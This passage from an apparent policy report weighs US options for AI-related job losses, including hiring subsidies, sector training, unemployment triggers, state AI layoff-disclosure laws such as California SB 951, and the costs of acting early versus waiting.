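A wage subsidy for young workers is expensive because the government also subsidizes jobs that would have existed anyway. Suppose a subsidy covers 16% of the pay of 100 young workers and leads firms to hire five more. The government pays 16% of 105 salaries, or 16.8 salaries, so each extra job costs about 3.4 salaries. If firms hire ten more, each extra job costs about 1.8 salaries. Johan Egebark and Niklas Kaunitz estimated that, early on, each extra job in Sweden cost more than four times as much as hiring someone directly at the average wage.

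A subsidy also helps only if AI costs nearly as much as the worker. In Fofanah's model, a firm fills a vacancy with AI if that is cheaper than the next applicant. If AI costs 90% of a wage, a 16% subsidy makes the person cheaper, but if AI does the whole job for 10% of a wage, no realistic subsidy will close the gap. The subsidy makes most sense while beginners still do useful work and learn from experienced colleagues, which is also when firms offer too few training places in Ide's model.

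Sector training programs prepare people for specific jobs that local employers are trying to fill, and usually screen applicants first. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomized trials of several such programs and found that they raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. One program, Year Up, gives people aged 18 to 24 about six months of classes and then a six-month internship. In its trial, participants earned roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year more than the control group for several years, and the program cost about $28,000 per participant. But Year Up trained many of them for jobs in IT support and financial operations, which are now among the jobs most exposed to AI.

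Apprenticeships combine training with a paid job, so they reach people who would otherwise not be hired. Brookings reports that they are growing in states run by either party. But they need an employer willing to take someone on. Firms offer fewer places when they expect to need fewer workers, so the government would probably have to pay a larger share of the cost just when AI is reducing demand for beginners.

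Finally, the government could pay benefits to people who have never worked. Denmark lets new graduates who join an unemployment fund claim benefits at a reduced rate. Such benefits replace some income but don't provide work experience, and more generous benefits can lengthen job searches.

The table compares these programs by when they help and what they would cost if AI never caused large job losses.

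| Program | Reaches people never hired? | When it helps most | Cost if the job losses never come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | No | After layoffs begin | Low, since few people claim |
| Short-time work | No | Just as layoffs would begin | Low |
| Retraining current staff | No | Before layoffs | Moderate, with some training wasted |
| Sector training and apprenticeships | Yes | When hiring slows | Low, since the skills are in demand anyway |
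| Hiring subsidy for all young workers | Yes | When hiring slows | High |
| Benefits for new graduates | Yes | When hiring slows | Moderate |

### Rules that act on a trigger

A government can pass a law now that takes effect only when a statistic crosses a set level, so that Congress doesn't spend months legislating after the harm has begun. Extended unemployment benefits already work this way, but the trigger can fail while unemployment is still high. In 2010, unemployment was very high but had stopped rising, so many states were about to fail the test that compared their unemployment rate with the previous two years. Congress had to let them compare it with a third year to keep the benefits going.

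The most prominent new proposal also ties benefits to the unemployment rate. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced in October 2026, would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, up from a maximum of 26, once the rate reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). It would also set national minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers. Anthropic's June policy framework has three tiers tied to the level of unemployment, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency.

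An unemployment trigger would probably miss the hiring phase. US unemployment was 4% in November. Even if each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs estimated by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US corresponded to an unemployed person, those people would account for less than one percentage point of the rate. A rise to 8.5% would take about five times as many. Anthropic's economists found that young people's entry into exposed occupations had fallen, but unemployment in those occupations had not risen.

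A trigger based on hires would take effect much sooner. The table uses the earlier example of an occupation in which 8% of workers leave each year and the need for labor falls by 3%, 6% and then 12%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires, compared with normal | −38% | −75% | −100% |
| Employment, compared with the start | −3% | −9% | −20% |
| Layoffs per 100 workers | 0 | 0 | 4 |

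The level of the trigger matters as much as the measure, and no single level suits every occupation. Suppose hires in an occupation normally vary by about 10% from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. A trigger set at a 10% fall would go off by chance about one year in six, and a trigger set at 25% less than once in a hundred years. Both would go off at the first-year fall of 38%. But in an occupation where 20% of workers leave each year, the same 3% fall in the need for labor cuts hires by only 15%, so the 25% trigger would not go off until the second year.

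Even a well-designed trigger can give a false alarm. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule had matched past US recessions closely. Unemployment crossed the threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed within a year.

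The harm from a false alarm depends on which policy it triggers. A trigger based on the gap Meng and Chen found would have gone off after two past recessions. AI wasn't the cause, but young people did need help finding work. Programs that help people regardless of why they are struggling can therefore use a trigger that doesn't identify the cause, while a tax on automation can't.

Employers may also respond to the rule. If firms know that a hiring subsidy starts when hires fall by 25%, they have a reason to delay hiring as the drop nears 25%, and those delays can trigger the subsidy. Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2019) found that a French hiring credit introduced in the 2008–2009 recession worked well partly because employers had not expected it, and estimated that a permanent one would have cost much more per job. One remedy is to backdate the subsidy to cover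 hires made in the months before the trigger, so that firms gain nothing by waiting.

A trigger that relies on employers to report that AI caused a job cut is the easiest to manipulate, because employers can give another reason. Government statistics are safer, but elected officials can still pressure the agency that produces them or suspend the rule when payments come due. The law should also set the level for stopping help closer to normal than the level for starting it. If both levels were the same, help could switch on and off every few months.

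### Laws that make employers report AI job cuts

Several states now ask employers to declare when AI is behind a layoff. California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, adds this disclosure to the state's version of the WARN Act. Littler, an employment law firm, notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* that the law leaves the size of layoff it covers, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged. Notices go to workers, the state employment agency, local workforce boards and local governments, according to Amendment's *SB951 California*. The employment agency will publish quarterly totals.

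New York has asked a similar question on its layoff notices since 2025. According to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, no employer cited AI in the first year. Yet employers across the country blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. Some of the difference may be because few announced cuts lead to a notice in New York. The difference also suggests that companies speak more freely about AI to investors than on a government form, especially when the form doesn't define what counts.

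In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill requiring firms with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects (*Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, Post-Journal, 2026). The reports would cover layoffs, shorter hours, new hires and posts left unfilled because of AI, with fines of up to $500 a day, according to a Taiwanese news report (Lin, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, when lawmakers were pressing her to do so (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

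| Law or bill | Status | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 951 | Signed, in force from July 2027 | Smaller layoffs, attrition, hiring cuts |
| New York layoff notices | In force since 2025 | The same, and no notice had cited AI |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | The same |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed, unsigned in early September 2026 | Firms with 50 or fewer staff, unless listed on a stock exchange |
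| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | Depends on employers' own judgment of the cause |
| Federal Workforce Transparency Act | In Senate committee | Employers that choose not to take part |

The federal Clarity Act, from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would also ask about posts that employers left unfilled because of AI. This is the right question for a delayed effect, but the hardest to answer. Managers know when they have dismissed someone, but for a job they never advertised, they have to say whether they would have advertised it without AI, when sales, interest rates and budgets were changing too. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, expresses doubt that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, let alone hires that didn't happen.

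Reports from employers would be more useful if they recorded facts and left researchers to work out what caused changes in employment. A firm could report how many people it hired, how many left and which AI systems it uses for which tasks, and researchers could then compare firms.

Congress is also considering broader changes. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes a June 2026 House discussion draft that would affect how employers carry out layoffs and increase federal monitoring of AI's effect on jobs. Most of the debate about the draft has been over its plan to override state AI laws.

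### Acting now or waiting

The best-known call for early action is an open letter from July 2026, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel Prize winners. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the letter warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. It asks leaders to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI toward complementing people. The letter is four sentences long, so economists who disagree about specific programs could sign it.

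Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November, argues for helping workers now, even though the speed and size of job losses are uncertain. Monroe's earlier article, *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (2026), argues that very large job losses would require other policies besides benefits. The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. This avoids the need to prove that AI was responsible, but help would still come only after someone loses a job.

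Researchers at Brookings disagree about how broad the response should be. *Getting to all-of-the-above* proposes that governments combine limits on automation, incentives for employers and workers, a better safety net and deeper changes such as a shorter working week. *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts uneven effects and recommends targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping intervention. If the effects are delayed, targeted policies have the advantage of helping beginners in exposed office jobs while the rest of the labor market looks healthy, but they need data detailed enough to identify those workers, which the government mostly lacks.

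The argument for waiting is that AI has had little effect on employment so far. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI's labor impact will emerge from the institutions that govern its use* describes the effects as small overall, uneven across occupations and shaped mainly by how firms and policymakers handle the technology. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the labor market was changing at about the same pace as it did with past technologies. If that continues, a large program would spend public money on a problem that ordinary hiring would solve.

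Waiting for clearer evidence also does harm, first to people starting their careers. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less, and that the loss took ten years to disappear. If the loss shrinks steadily, it adds up to about 45% of one year's pay, or $22,500 for someone who would have earned $50,000 a year. A hiring slump confined to some occupations would probably do less harm than a recession, but a program that starts 30 months late can't help those graduates in their first years of work.

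The cost of acting too early varies widely between programs. If all 208,000 workers in Goldman Sachs's count of layoffs attributed to AI had drawn the old maximum of $10,000 in wage insurance, the total would have been about $2.1 billion over three and a half years. A program open to everyone who loses a long-held job would cost more. About 2.6 million Americans lost such jobs between 2021 and 2023, and if a quarter of them had drawn the maximum, the program would have cost a little over $2 billion a year.

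A Swedish-style subsidy would cost far more. If about 11 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs and earn $40,000 on average, subsidizing 16% of their pay would cost about $70 billion a year, whether or not AI was hurting their job prospects.

A government can weigh the risk of preparing unnecessarily against the risk of preparing too late by asking how likely large job losses must be for early action to be worthwhile. Suppose keeping a wage insurance program ready costs $100 million a year, or $500 million over five years. Without it, suppose 500,000 displaced workers would each lose $5,000 while Congress sets one up, a total of $2.5 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of those layoffs within five years is above 20%. To be worthwhile, a subsidy costing $350 billion over the same period would have to prevent more than 100 times as much harm, even if the layoffs were certain.

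A delayed effect on employment suggests passing insurance-type programs now and having expensive programs start only when a trigger is met. Sector training can also start now, because it prepares workers for jobs that employers are already struggling to fill. Programs can also end before anyone needs them. For example, the trade program that produced the best American evidence on wage insurance stopped taking new workers five months before ChatGPT came out.

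Six bills on AI and jobs introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 concentrated on data and training, according to GovAI. In addition to such measures, GovAI recommends strengthening unemployment insurance and planning for severe scenarios. One of the bills would set up a commission to report on AI's likely effects within seven months and recommend laws within thirteen, according to MeriTalk's *House companion proposal aims to launch commission to study AI*. In the earlier example, layoffs begin after 24 months, and passing a law and delivering help takes 18 months. If the commission started work on the first day and Congress acted only on its recommendations, help would arrive after 31 months, 7 months after the layoffs began.
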